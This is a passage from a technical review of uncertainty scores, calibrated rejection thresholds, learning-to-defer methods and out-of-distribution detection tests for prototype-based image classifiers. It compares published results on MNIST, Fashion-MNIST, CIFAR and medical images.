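With $c = 0.3$, a threshold of 0.95 gives a lower total loss than never rejecting, because a third of the 1,752 rejected images were errors, which is more than 30%. But that average includes the 833 images between the two thresholds, and rejecting those gives a higher loss than answering them. The sensible procedure is to sort labelled images by $U_E$ and keep lowering the threshold until the error rate among the next few hundred images falls to $c$.

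Chow assumed the class probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that his rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would still accept the smeared 5 from the first section, because its reported probability is practically 1.

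### Why a threshold of 0.95 rejects more than 5%

$U_E$ is a rank, so if new images resembled the reference images, 5% of them would score above 0.95. The real shares are higher.

| Threshold | Expected share rejected | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

The likely cause is that the reference images come from the training set. Training moved those images towards their own class's Gaussian, because both the interpretability loss and the classification loss reward that. The model wasn't trained on new images, so they lie farther out, and too many of them look unusual when compared with the training distances.

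A modest difference in spread between training and new images is enough to produce rejection rates like these. Suppose the training images of a class have a standard deviation of 1 along a line and new images have one of 1.45. The three thresholds would then reject about 2%, 8% and 18% of new images, close to the rates in the Fashion-MNIST column. In 40 dimensions with equal variances, increasing the standard deviation by only 8% would raise the share rejected at the 0.95 threshold from 5% to about 18%.

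Misclassified images also raise the rejection rate, because $U_E$ compares an input with training images *labelled* as its nearest class. A shirt that lands among the pullovers is therefore compared with real pullovers. This can't explain the whole gap, though. At 0.99, the model rejected about 519 of the roughly 9,200 Fashion-MNIST images it had classified correctly, or 5.6% instead of the expected 1%. A difference between the training and test images would also raise the rejection rate, and these figures can't separate that from the effect of training.

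In *Learning vector quantization as an interpretable classifier for the detection of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), Kaden, Bohnsack and colleagues built a prototype classifier that labels virus genomes as type A, B or C. It describes each genome by the frequencies of the 64 possible three-letter sequences of bases, maps these frequencies to two dimensions and assigns the genome to the nearest of three prototypes. It rejects a genome that lies farther from its nearest prototype than 95% of the training genomes assigned to that prototype.

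The model rejected seven of the 156 training genomes, or 4.5%, and classified the rest correctly. Kaden and colleagues then ran it on genomes available in another database by 19 April 2020. It assigned 467 to a type and rejected 495. (These add up to 962, but the paper gives the dataset's size as 892.) Kaden and colleagues suspect the rejections were due to accumulated mutations, particularly in the genomes from March. The rejected genomes were scattered around the known types and did not form their own cluster, so there was no sign of a single new type.

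That interpretation is plausible, but a threshold based on training distances would probably have rejected more than 5% of new genomes even if the virus had not changed. A held-out set from the same weeks as the training genomes would have shown how much of the jump came from changes in the virus. The new genomes also had no type labels, so the study could not test whether rejection removed any errors.

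### Ranking against images kept out of training

Computing the rank against a calibration set, which the model never saw in training, fixes this. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that does this for any score. The method belongs to conformal inference, a family of techniques that turn a model's scores into ranks with a provable error rate. The version for prototype distances has four steps.

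1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. For every calibration image, find the class $c$ with the smallest average distance $\bar\delta_c$, and sort the images into groups by that nearest class.
3. For a new input $x$ whose nearest class is $c$, take the $n$ calibration images in the same group and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \bar\delta_c(x_i) \ge \bar\delta_c(x)\}}{n + 1}.$$

4. Reject the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of familiar inputs that the user is willing to reject.

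If a group has 99 calibration images and three of them lie at least as far out as the input, then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$ and the model rejects the input at $\alpha = 0.05$. If five of them do, $p = 0.06$ and the model accepts it. Grouping by nearest class instead of by label treats calibration images and new images alike, so a shirt whose nearest class is pullover is compared with other images nearest to that class, including other shirts.

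The proof uses symmetry: if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images in its group, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among all $n + 1$ distances. Its chance of being among the farthest 5% is therefore at most 5%. The proof does not require the distances to follow a Gaussian distribution or the encoder to work well.

The "+1" in the formula limits how small $p$ can be. With 99 images in a group, $p$ cannot fall below 0.01, and rejecting at $\alpha = 0.001$ requires at least 999 images per group. The validation set that Vadillo and colleagues held back contains about 600 MNIST images per digit. Using the same images to choose the model's settings and to calibrate it would weaken the guarantee, so a careful user would reserve part of the set for calibration only.

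On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold that actually rejected 5% of images would lie between 0.99 and 0.999 on the uncalibrated scale. It would catch fewer errors than the 0.99 threshold, and far fewer than users might expect from the published results for 0.95.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is a bound on false alarms. For an input from the same source as the calibration set,

$$\Pr\big(p(x) \le \alpha\big) \le \alpha.$$

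The probability here covers the random choice of both the calibration set and the new input, so the false-alarm rate for any one set can exceed $\alpha$. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of this rate over possible calibration sets. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the rate has an appreciable chance of exceeding 15% with 100 calibration images, but is very unlikely to exceed 12% with 1,600. For a group of 599 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rate is usually between about 3.5% and 7%.

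They also provide an adjustment for users who have only one calibration set. It raises each $p$ so that the bound holds for a chosen share of possible sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration images, a $p$ of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The model then rejects fewer inputs, including fewer of the truly strange ones.

Unnoticed outliers in the calibration set have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually push the false-alarm rate below the chosen level, because they occupy the extreme ranks. Digits like the highly unusual ones that Vadillo and colleagues found in the MNIST test set would have this effect if they were in the calibration set.

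Most flags can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a digit reader receives 10,000 ordinary digits and 50 letters. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it may flag 500 digits, so even if it also flags every letter, about 91% of its flags are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share. Given the $p$ values of all $m$ inputs, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest values.

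Standard proofs for such procedures often assume independent $p$ values, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that values computed from one calibration set depend on each other. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average over calibration sets. However, Fisher's method, which pools the values to test whether a batch contains anything strange, raises too many false alarms. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, the false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

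None of these results limits the error rate among accepted inputs. The 7 without a top stroke lies close to the prototype of a 1, so the model accepts it and misclassifies it. If a calibrated threshold rejects 500 of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, the other 9,500 could contain anywhere from 300 to 800 errors (3.2% to 8.4%), depending on how well distance predicts mistakes. The guarantee also doesn't cover detection of novel inputs, since the encoder may place one right next to a prototype.

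Bounding the error rate on accepted images requires fresh labelled images that were not used to choose the threshold. If a fixed threshold accepts 1,000 of them and the model gets 27 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2.7%, and a standard binomial calculation puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. These figures no longer apply if the kinds of input change.

### Combining the three scores

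A model can withhold its prediction, its explanation or both, and the best choice depends on which scores are high. The table below combines total entropy, which measures prediction uncertainty, with the overlap score $U_A$ and the distance-rank score $U_E$.

| Total entropy | $U_A$ | $U_E$ | Typical case | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | a clean 6 | accept | show the nearest prototypes |
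| low | low | high | a barred 7 or a smeared 5 | defer | withhold, and warn that no prototype is representative |
| high | high | low | a 4 that could be a 9, but ordinary in other respects | defer, or get more information | show prototypes of both classes |
| high | high | high | a digit at the edge of two classes, or a shape that resembles neither | defer | show both classes if a prototype lies close, otherwise warn |
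| high | low | low | a doubtful digit between a uniform class and a varied one | defer | show prototypes of both classes |
| high | low | high | a strange input on which the draws still disagree | defer | withhold, and warn |
| low | high | either | usually too few draws | repeat with more draws | wait for the new scores |

Low entropy is nearly incompatible with a very high $U_A$. If two distance curves share 80% of their area, the rival's prototype must be closer in at least 32% of draws, so the average probability of the predicted class can't exceed 84%. If a prediction appears to have both low entropy and a very high $U_A$, the smoothed curves are probably too wide because they come from too few draws.

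Deferring every high $U_E$ case is cautious. The model classified the barred 7 correctly, and a user who cares only about the class might accept some of these predictions after checking the error rate at that level of $U_E$, though the explanation would still be poor. Vadillo and colleagues tested rejection only by $U_E$, so the rest of the table is based on how the scores behaved in small worked examples.

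Each column needs its own threshold. Calibration ranks can set the threshold for $U_E$, and labelled images can help estimate the entropy at which the expected loss from accepting a prediction equals the loss from rejecting it. But if each of three scores flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they may flag up to 15%.

Zhu and colleagues use a shorter rule that covers only the explanation. The system withholds the explanation for novel inputs, shows a counterfactual for ambiguous ones, and lists the most influential features when novelty and ambiguity are both low. The reasoning is that an ambiguous case lies close to examples of another class, so a nearby counterfactual exists, but small changes to the input can rearrange the list of important features.

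They tested this on ten datasets of tabular records. Their most successful measure of ambiguity uses the nearest training examples. Its rank correlation with the distance to the counterfactual was negative on every dataset, from −0.45 to −0.89. This is partly due to how the measure is defined, because a point surrounded by several classes must have a neighbour from another class. Expected entropy, which Vadillo and colleagues use for prediction ambiguity, gave weaker correlations, two of them positive.

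The evidence about feature lists was more mixed. With the nearest-neighbour measure, higher ambiguity went with less stable lists on seven datasets, but the correlation was negative on the other three. After Zhu and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases with the highest novelty, the correlation was negative on only one dataset. On a wine dataset, it rose from −0.31 to 0.52. This supports checking novelty before ambiguity. On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues showed how many explanations each threshold would reject and gave one example of a meaningless counterfactual. They did not test whether the rule helped users.

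Checking novelty first with $U_E$ could hide the counterfactual from the users who need it, because $U_E$ is often high for inputs halfway between two classes. The fourth row of the table avoids this by checking whether any sampled prototype is close to the input.

### Deferring to a person

In Chow's rule, a rejection has a fixed cost. When the case goes to a person, the cost includes the chance that the person is wrong too. The deferral rule from the first section accounts for this when only accuracy matters. With $m$ as the expert's answer and $y$ as the true class, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the condition for deferring as

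$$\Pr(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_k \Pr(y = k \mid x).$$

Suppose an expert would classify 70% of the high-scoring Fashion-MNIST images correctly. Sending the 919 images above 0.99 to this expert replaces about 400 model errors with 276 expert errors. Sending the next 833 as well replaces 177 model errors with 250, so the team does worse than if the model had classified those 833 itself. Here $c$ is the expert's 30% error rate, and the totals match the middle row of the cost table. The comparison depends on the expert's accuracy on these particular images, which may be much lower than on ordinary ones because people also find blurred or unusual pictures hard.

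That accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The share of healthy scans that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. It can therefore be right to defer an input at eight o'clock but not at noon. Mou and colleagues add a recurrent network that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts the decision to defer. On three tasks with simulated experts, it outperformed a method that ignores time. For one task, they based the simulation on the accuracy curves of real annotators.

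Deferral can itself cause the decline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on the number of cases already handled. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the expert warms up and then declines towards 50%. Every deferred case moves the expert further along this curve, so a system that sends many moderately hard cases early leaves a tired expert for the hardest ones later. The paper's method learns when to save the expert's attention, within a set limit on deferrals. At every level of coverage tested, it was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. The fatigue in these tests was also simulated.

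Waiting time adds another cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that pass questions to experts with a queue. The optimal rule is to defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of making the queue longer. As an illustration, suppose an error costs 1, a review costs 0.1, and each case in the queue costs 0.01 per round. The experts finish a case in half of all rounds, so each case takes them two rounds on average. If no further cases arrive, adding a case to an empty queue costs 0.02 in waiting time, and adding one behind nine others costs 0.2. The system should then defer when the error probability is above 12% if the queue is empty, and above 30% if nine cases are waiting.

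The 833 Fashion-MNIST images, with an error rate of 21%, would be worth deferring only while the queue is short. This calculation follows Saketos and colleagues in assuming that the experts are always right. With several experts, the decision also depends on who is free. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method on experts whose availability and accuracy change over time, and *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds long-run limits on how many cases each expert can take.

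All these systems have to estimate accuracy from incomplete feedback. In the setting of Saketos and colleagues, the true answer is known only after an expert reviews the case. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy, which makes it defer more often while evidence is scarce. A prototype classifier that defers only high scores likewise gets no feedback on low-scoring errors, such as the 7 without a top stroke. Sending a small random sample of accepted cases for review would reveal such errors.

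### Deferring to another measurement

Sometimes the useful next step is to take a better measurement. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies insect species from photographs and, when necessary, from DNA. Genetic data are expensive, and collecting them often means capturing or killing the animal. The system has one prototype network for photographs and another for genetic sequences, and it averages their scores, with weights, to get a final score for each species.

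Before anyone collects DNA, the system estimates the genetic scores from the photograph. It puts a margin around each estimate, based on how wrong such estimates tend to be on a calibration set. The system then checks the worst case, in which the leading species gets the lowest genetic score within its margin and every other species gets the highest within its own. If the leading species still ranks first, the system gives its answer without DNA.

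For example, suppose both networks have equal weight. Species A scores 8 on the photograph and has an estimated genetic score of 7, while species B scores 5 and 4. With a margin of 1, the worst-case totals are 7 for A and 5 for B, so DNA is unnecessary. With a margin of 4, the totals are 5.5 and 6.5, so the system requests DNA.

The tests covered 516 insect species, with accuracy averaged over species so that common ones would not dominate.

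| Model | Accuracy | Classified without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 79.06% | 100% |
| Photographs, with DNA when needed ($\alpha = 0.05$) | 97.32% | 40.26% |
| DNA only | 98.16% | 0% |

The combined system's accuracy was within a percentage point of the DNA-only prototype network's, and it needed no genetic data for two in five insects. Bahng and colleagues also built a decision tree that compares an insect with either an image prototype or a genetic one at each branching point. If an insect's path includes only image prototypes, the tree can classify it without genetic data. The tree classified 76.15% of insects this way, but its accuracy was only 82.60%.

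Here, unlike for $U_E$, the conformal margin concerns the chance that DNA would change the answer, and an answer that DNA would leave unchanged can still be wrong. The statistical guarantee is also weaker than $\alpha$ suggests. The images used to set the margins had also guided the choice of the model's settings, and each species' score had its own margin, with no correction for the number of species. In practice, the system wrongly skipped DNA much less often than $\alpha$ at nearly every level tested. A stricter version used one joint margin for all the scores. It was so cautious that the model could skip DNA only by relying much more on photographs, and its accuracy fell about 12% below that of the DNA-only prototype network. Neither version's guarantee covers species absent from the training data, because the margins apply only to insects like those in the calibration set.

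## Testing the scores against simpler ones and on unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated threshold limits how many ordinary inputs a model rejects, but it doesn't determine how many of the rejected inputs are misclassified or unfamiliar. Measuring that requires labelled test images and unfamiliar ones. A new uncertainty score also needs to be compared with simpler scores, because it is only worth using if it does better than those any classifier already provides.

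### What a fair test requires

A score can be good at finding familiar inputs that the model will misclassify but bad at finding inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, or the reverse, so the two tasks need separate tests.

For misclassified inputs, the test should compare scores at equal coverage. An error–coverage curve does this for every level of coverage. It plots the error rate among accepted images as more of the test images are accepted, from least to most uncertain. The area under the curve, which is its average height, summarises the score's performance in one number, and lower is better.

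Two reference values help in reading that number. If a model has an overall error rate of $e$ and rejects images at random, the curve is flat and its area is $e$. A perfect score would reject every error before any correct answer, which gives an area of

$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

With Prob-PSENN's 8% error rate on Fashion-MNIST, the area is 8% for random rejection and 0.33% for a perfect score.

A test of prototype distributions should include at least these alternatives:

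- the highest class probability and the total entropy, which the model computes anyway
- the distance from the encoded input to its nearest training images, which needs no prototypes
- the distance to one fixed prototype per class, which shows whether the distribution adds anything
- an ensemble of separately trained networks, which takes several times as much computation

All of these except the ensemble should use the same trained network. Otherwise a better encoder could make a worse score look good.

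The usual measure of how well a score detects unfamiliar images is the AUROC between familiar and unfamiliar ones, given here as a percentage. Tests should report separate results for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, such as letters shown to a digit model, and those that do not, such as shoes. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) presents PALM, which gives each class six prototypes on a sphere and trains the encoder to cluster images tightly around them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PALM reached 93.0% on dissimilar images, compared with 77.8% for a simpler score, the highest class probability of an ordinary network. On similar images, which are harder to detect, PALM reached only 76.9%, compared with 80.3% for the simpler score. Averaging the two tests would put PALM about six points ahead and hide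 its worse result on similar images.

How the images are prepared can also make detection too easy. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values by an average. If that average comes from the current batch of test images, a batch containing only shoes can be easier to detect because its images affect the average. Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024) avoided this in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* by fixing the averages after training and processing both datasets identically.

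### Prob-PSENN's tests

Vadillo and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of images rejected, but only for their own score, $U_E$. On Fashion-MNIST, rejecting the 919 images above the 0.99 threshold removed about half of the 800 errors. Rejecting 919 images at random would have removed about 74 errors, and a perfect score would have removed them all.

The curve for the highest class probability could be above or below this one. If rejecting the same number of images by that probability caught 500 errors, the remaining error rate would be 3.3% instead of 4.4%, and $U_E$ would be worse for raising accuracy. The published error rates for rejected images don't show which score is better, because they come from the older fixed-prototype classifier.

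Two of the missing comparisons would have taken little work. Prob-PSENN already computes class probabilities for every image, and Vadillo and colleagues had trained a fixed-prototype version of the same network to compare accuracy. The comparison with fixed prototypes matters more, because fixed prototypes in the right places might reject images just as well as prototype distributions do.

$U_E$ may do worse than class probabilities on an error–coverage curve even if it is useful, because it rejects images like the barred 7, which the model classifies correctly but explains with a poor match. Rejecting such an image lowers coverage without removing an error, but a user who cares about the explanation might still find the rejection useful.

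To test novelty, Vadillo and colleagues took a model trained on digits and gave it test images from MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and K-MNIST (Japanese characters). (The text gives the number of images as 1,000, but the figure caption gives it as 10,000.) Nearly all the clothing and Japanese characters had a very high $U_E$, unlike the digits. The result is encouraging, but the paper gives only histograms, with no AUROC or comparison with another score.

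Separating clothing from digits is also easy. Sit and colleagues measured novelty by the distance to the nearest class mean and got an AUROC of 99.2% on this task. An ordinary network's highest class probability, which doesn't use distance, got 98.4%. The reverse task, detecting digits with a clothing model, was harder and more informative. The distance scored 95.1% and an ordinary network 84.3%, though the second figure comes from an earlier paper. Vadillo and colleagues report their novelty test only for the digit model.

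Japanese characters are closer to digits than clothing is, since the characters and digits are both made of handwritten strokes, but most of the characters still look unlike any digit. Latin letters would be a harder test, and Vadillo and colleagues already had them because they trained another model on the letters and digits of E-MNIST. Training the model on six digits and showing it the other four would be harder still.

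Tests on unfamiliar inputs should use the average distance itself as well as its rank, because the rank hardly changes beyond the edge of a class. $U_E$ alone therefore can't easily distinguish the 1.4% of MNIST digits that score above 0.999 from foreign inputs.

### MGProto on birds, cars and pets

Wang and colleagues tested MGProto's overall fit score, $p(x)$, by training on one set of photographs and treating others as unfamiliar. They report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar test images, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, FPR95 measures performance at one threshold that someone might use.

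The comparison is with PIP-Net, the part-based classifier mentioned in the first section. Both models use a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | PIP-Net | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9% | 0.08% |

MGProto accepted fewer unfamiliar images than PIP-Net in all six tests. If the models trained on cars were shown 1,000 bird photographs, MGProto would accept 32 and PIP-Net 78. Both had the most trouble telling some animals from others, and when the models trained on birds were shown pets, MGProto's advantage was only half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues also used a separate collection of dog breeds, but only to measure accuracy.

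None of these tests pairs similar kinds of input. A birdwatcher's app will rarely receive a photograph of a car, but it will often receive a species missing from its list, and the tests don't cover that case. They also don't compare the scores with either of two simpler ones, the highest class probability and the nearest-neighbour distance.

One of the paper's examples suggests a still simpler baseline, the single highest score. When the bird model received a photograph of a Keeshond, a breed of dog, its scores for the 200 species added up to 1.503. This was below the threshold, so the model rejected the image. It accepted the Le Conte's sparrow from the earlier example, whose scores added up to 2.429. Almost all of this difference comes from the two best-matching species. Without them, the totals are 1.405 for the dog and 1.434 for the sparrow. The best species alone scored 0.057 for the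 dog and 0.891 for the sparrow. The highest score might therefore detect unfamiliar images at least as well as the sum over all species, though two photographs can't establish that.

Wang and colleagues compared MGProto with standard detection scores on CIFAR-10, using five sets of unfamiliar images, including house numbers, scenes and textures. Lu and colleagues used the same five sets and an encoder of the same size, so the table combines results from both papers. The lower rows use an encoder with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away.

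| Score | Encoder | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | ordinary | 59.0% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | ordinary | 37.9% | 86.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ordinary | 30.8% | 94.2% |
| MGProto | its own | 23.8% | 95.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | contrastive | 14.6% | 97.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | contrastive | 13.7% | 97.2% |
| PALM | its own | 15.0% | 97.6% |

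On average, MGProto did better than all three scores computed on an ordinary encoder, although it accepted 28.6% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9.2%. But changing the encoder's training lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour distance from 30.8% to 13.7%, well below MGProto's. MGProto's lead over the ordinary scores could therefore come from its encoder, whose training includes an extra loss that also pulls images of a class together. Computing the nearest-neighbour distance in MGProto's encoder would show how much the Gaussian prototypes contribute.

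### ProtoDistVAE from digits to photographs

Of these models, ProtoDistVAE has had the broadest test. Orglmeister and colleagues used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that sorts unfamiliar images by whether they are similar to the training images. They took the other methods' results from the benchmark. The dropout method in the table switches off random parts of one network and averages the predictions. All figures are AUROCs.

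| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | ProtoDistVAE | Nearest neighbour | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | similar | 99.9% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| MNIST | dissimilar | 100% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 80.0% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | dissimilar | 90.6% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 65.3% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | dissimilar | 74.2% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
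| ImageNet | similar | 69.6% | 80.8% | – | – |
| ImageNet | dissimilar | 80.1% | 98.0% | – | – |

ProtoDistVAE is the best of the four on digits and the worst on photographs, except that it narrowly beats dropout on dissimilar images for CIFAR-10. The pattern is the same when the unfamiliar images are classes withheld from one dataset. With six familiar digits and four unfamiliar ones, ProtoDistVAE scored 98.4% and the nearest-neighbour distance 97.5%. With six familiar CIFAR-10 classes, ProtoDistVAE scored 76.6% and the nearest-neighbour distance 86.9%. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence about photographs. This limits what can be concluded from Prob-PSENN's novelty test, which used only an MNIST model.

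Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that the model performs poorly with many varied classes because it uses a single latent space both to classify images and to estimate where familiar images lie, and the two tasks can interfere with each other. Larger images also cause problems because they are harder to reconstruct.

An AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images does not measure whether familiar images are classified correctly, so on its own it would understate how often a model is wrong. ProtoDistVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 48.8%, against about 77% for ordinary classifiers. If it accepted 950 of 1,000 familiar images, at least 462 of its answers would be wrong.

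The railway test was closer to real use. A camera on a commuter train filmed ordinary journeys, and an automatic detector cropped out the regions it classified as trains or people. Orglmeister and colleagues checked the results by hand, which gave them 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 false detections. They trained the model only on the people and trains, then tested whether it could flag the false detections as unfamiliar. Its best version reached an AUROC of 88.8%, which means that when a false detection was paired at random with a real person or train, the false detection got the higher novelty score about eight times in nine. This version and PixMix, a method that trains on images mixed with fractal patterns, were among the best in the comparison.

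Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this result to the uniformity of the scenes. The images show trains and people from the same angles, with little variation in weather, lighting or colour, so the training images cover most of what a familiar object can look like. The model can then learn a compact region for each class. They think uniformity also explains why an ensemble did worse than usual here, because ensembles rely on disagreement between networks, and networks trained on such similar images rarely disagree.

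That explanation also limits how far the result applies. A new camera position or a winter with heavy snow would make ordinary trains look different, and the model might reject them. The test images came from the same recordings as the training images, so the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

The input at −20 in the one-dimensional example was easy to detect by distance because it lay far from both classes. Encoders often put unfamiliar images where distance detects them less easily. When Orglmeister and colleagues mapped the latent space of a CIFAR-10 model, images from CIFAR-100 appeared mainly between the class prototypes.

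They also found that scores comparing distances across classes detected such images better than the distance to the nearest prototype, which is close to what $U_E$ uses. One of these scores divides the distance to the predicted class's prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. With prototypes at 0 and 4, this ratio is 0 for an input at 0, 0.5 for one at 2 and 0.45 for one at −20. It therefore flags both the input between the classes and the one far outside them, which the softmax misses. However, the ratio no longer shows whether the input is ambiguous or novel.

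In the worst case, the encoder puts an unfamiliar image right beside familiar ones, which Sit and colleagues call feature collapse. This can happen because a classifier only needs to keep the information that separates its classes. Suppose every image has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first separates the classes, and the second is 0 in all the training images. An encoder that outputs only $x_1$ can classify these images perfectly, but it gives an input at (0, 50) the same code as one at (0, 0), which might be the centre of a class. Every score computed from the code is the same for both inputs, whether it uses distance, density, overlap or entropy.

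Prob-PSENN's reconstruction loss doesn't rule this out. It forces the encoder to keep details that vary among the training images, but $x_2$ never varies, so the decoder can always output 0 for it. At test time, though, the decoder would turn the code of (0, 50) into (0, 0), and the squared reconstruction error would be 2,500. Prob-PSENN has a decoder too, so it could use this error as another warning with almost no extra computation, but Vadillo and colleagues did not test this.

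The reconstruction error appears to matter a great deal in ProtoDistVAE. For dissimilar images on CIFAR-10, a score based only on prototype distances reached an AUROC of 76.3%, while the full version with the reconstruction error reached 90.6%. The two versions also differed in their decoder training losses and distance scores, so the reconstruction error may not account for the entire gain. This error is also not enough on its own to flag unfamiliar images, because some decoders reconstruct them well.

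Another remedy, used by an earlier method called DUQ, is to train the encoder with a penalty that controls how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. The penalty is meant to prevent feature collapse. In Sit and colleagues' comparison, DUQ scored 95.5% at detecting digits as unfamiliar inputs to a model trained on clothing images, close to the 95.1% that their own method reached without the penalty.

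Models that flag low-density inputs can fail even if the encoder keeps all the relevant information. Orglmeister and colleagues cite earlier work in which density models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Suppose the codes of familiar images have a variance of 1 in each of 40 directions, while those of some plainer, unfamiliar images have the same mean and a variance of 0.5. The average squared distance to the mean is then 40 for the familiar images and 20 for the unfamiliar ones. A Gaussian fitted to the familiar images gives a higher density to codes nearer its mean, so the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood in about 98% of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, and the AUROC is about 2%, far worse than guessing.

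$U_E$ would fail in the same way. Flagging unusually short distances as well as long ones would help here, but not with an unfamiliar image whose distance was typical.

AUROCs below 50% occur in practice. ProtoVAE, the model on which ProtoDistVAE builds, had an AUROC of 30.7% for dissimilar images when it had a large latent space and its familiar data came from ImageNet. The AUROC was calculated from the highest class probability, so the model was usually more confident about the dissimilar images than about the familiar ones.

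### Medical images and pretrained encoders

Prototype models are popular in medical research, but few studies test them on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging published up to November 2026. Of these, 234 were on classification, nine on anomaly detection and three on open-set recognition, which means classifying known conditions while detecting unknown ones.

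*MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) is a medical example of comparison at equal coverage. The researchers added prototypes and an uncertainty estimate to an image classifier and tested it on mammograms showing benign or malignant findings. Like vacuity, the estimate is based on the amount of evidence for each class, not on distance to prototypes. The model uses it to suppress doubtful regions of the image, and the researchers varied the strength of this suppression between 0 and 1.

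The original classifier had an area under the error–coverage curve of 0.213 and was 79.3% accurate on the most confident half of its predictions. The best setting of the new model reduced the area to 0.181, but its accuracy on the most confident half was only 79.8%. Across the 15 settings tested, the area was lower than the original's in six and higher in nine, reaching 0.335 in the worst case. Choosing the best setting from these same results would overestimate the benefit.

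Some of the figures are also inconsistent. At a strength of 0.55, Sibhai and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.8% on all cases and 59.3% at 90% coverage. Even if the predictions for all rejected cases had been correct, overall accuracy would be at most 63.4%, so the two figures can't come from the same predictions. The study includes no unfamiliar images.

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) tested prototype distances on unfamiliar medical images using FLAIR, a model pretrained on photographs of the retina and written descriptions. Without further training, FLAIR classifies an image by comparing its code with the codes of class names, here "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy". PROTON adds a prototype for each class, the average code of up to 100 recent test images that FLAIR assigned to that class with a probability of at least 0.7. It measures a new image's novelty by combining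 the highest class probability with the angle between the image's code and the nearest prototype.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, highest class probability | AUROC, PROTON | FPR95, PROTON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye diseases not on the list | 53.9% | 62.7% | 79.0% |
| Retinas photographed with an ultra-wide-field camera | 42.4% | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| Everyday photographs from ImageNet | 76.4% | 84.5% | 41.7% |

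Prototype distance helped in every row, and it helped most with wide-field images, which came from a new type of camera. The class probabilities were useless for these images because the model was as confident about them as about ordinary ones, even though the wide-field images had codes in a different part of the latent space. Adding the distance with a fixed weight of one half raised their AUROC from 42.4% to 57.9%, and the full method raised it further. Tests on X-rays and tissue samples, which used other pretrained models, showed larger gains, from 44.7% to 90.4% and from 45.3% to 84.2%.

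The results in the last column are less encouraging, because a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar retinal images would also accept 79% of images showing other eye diseases and 42% of everyday photographs. A clinic could not rely on this score to keep unsuitable images away from the classifier.

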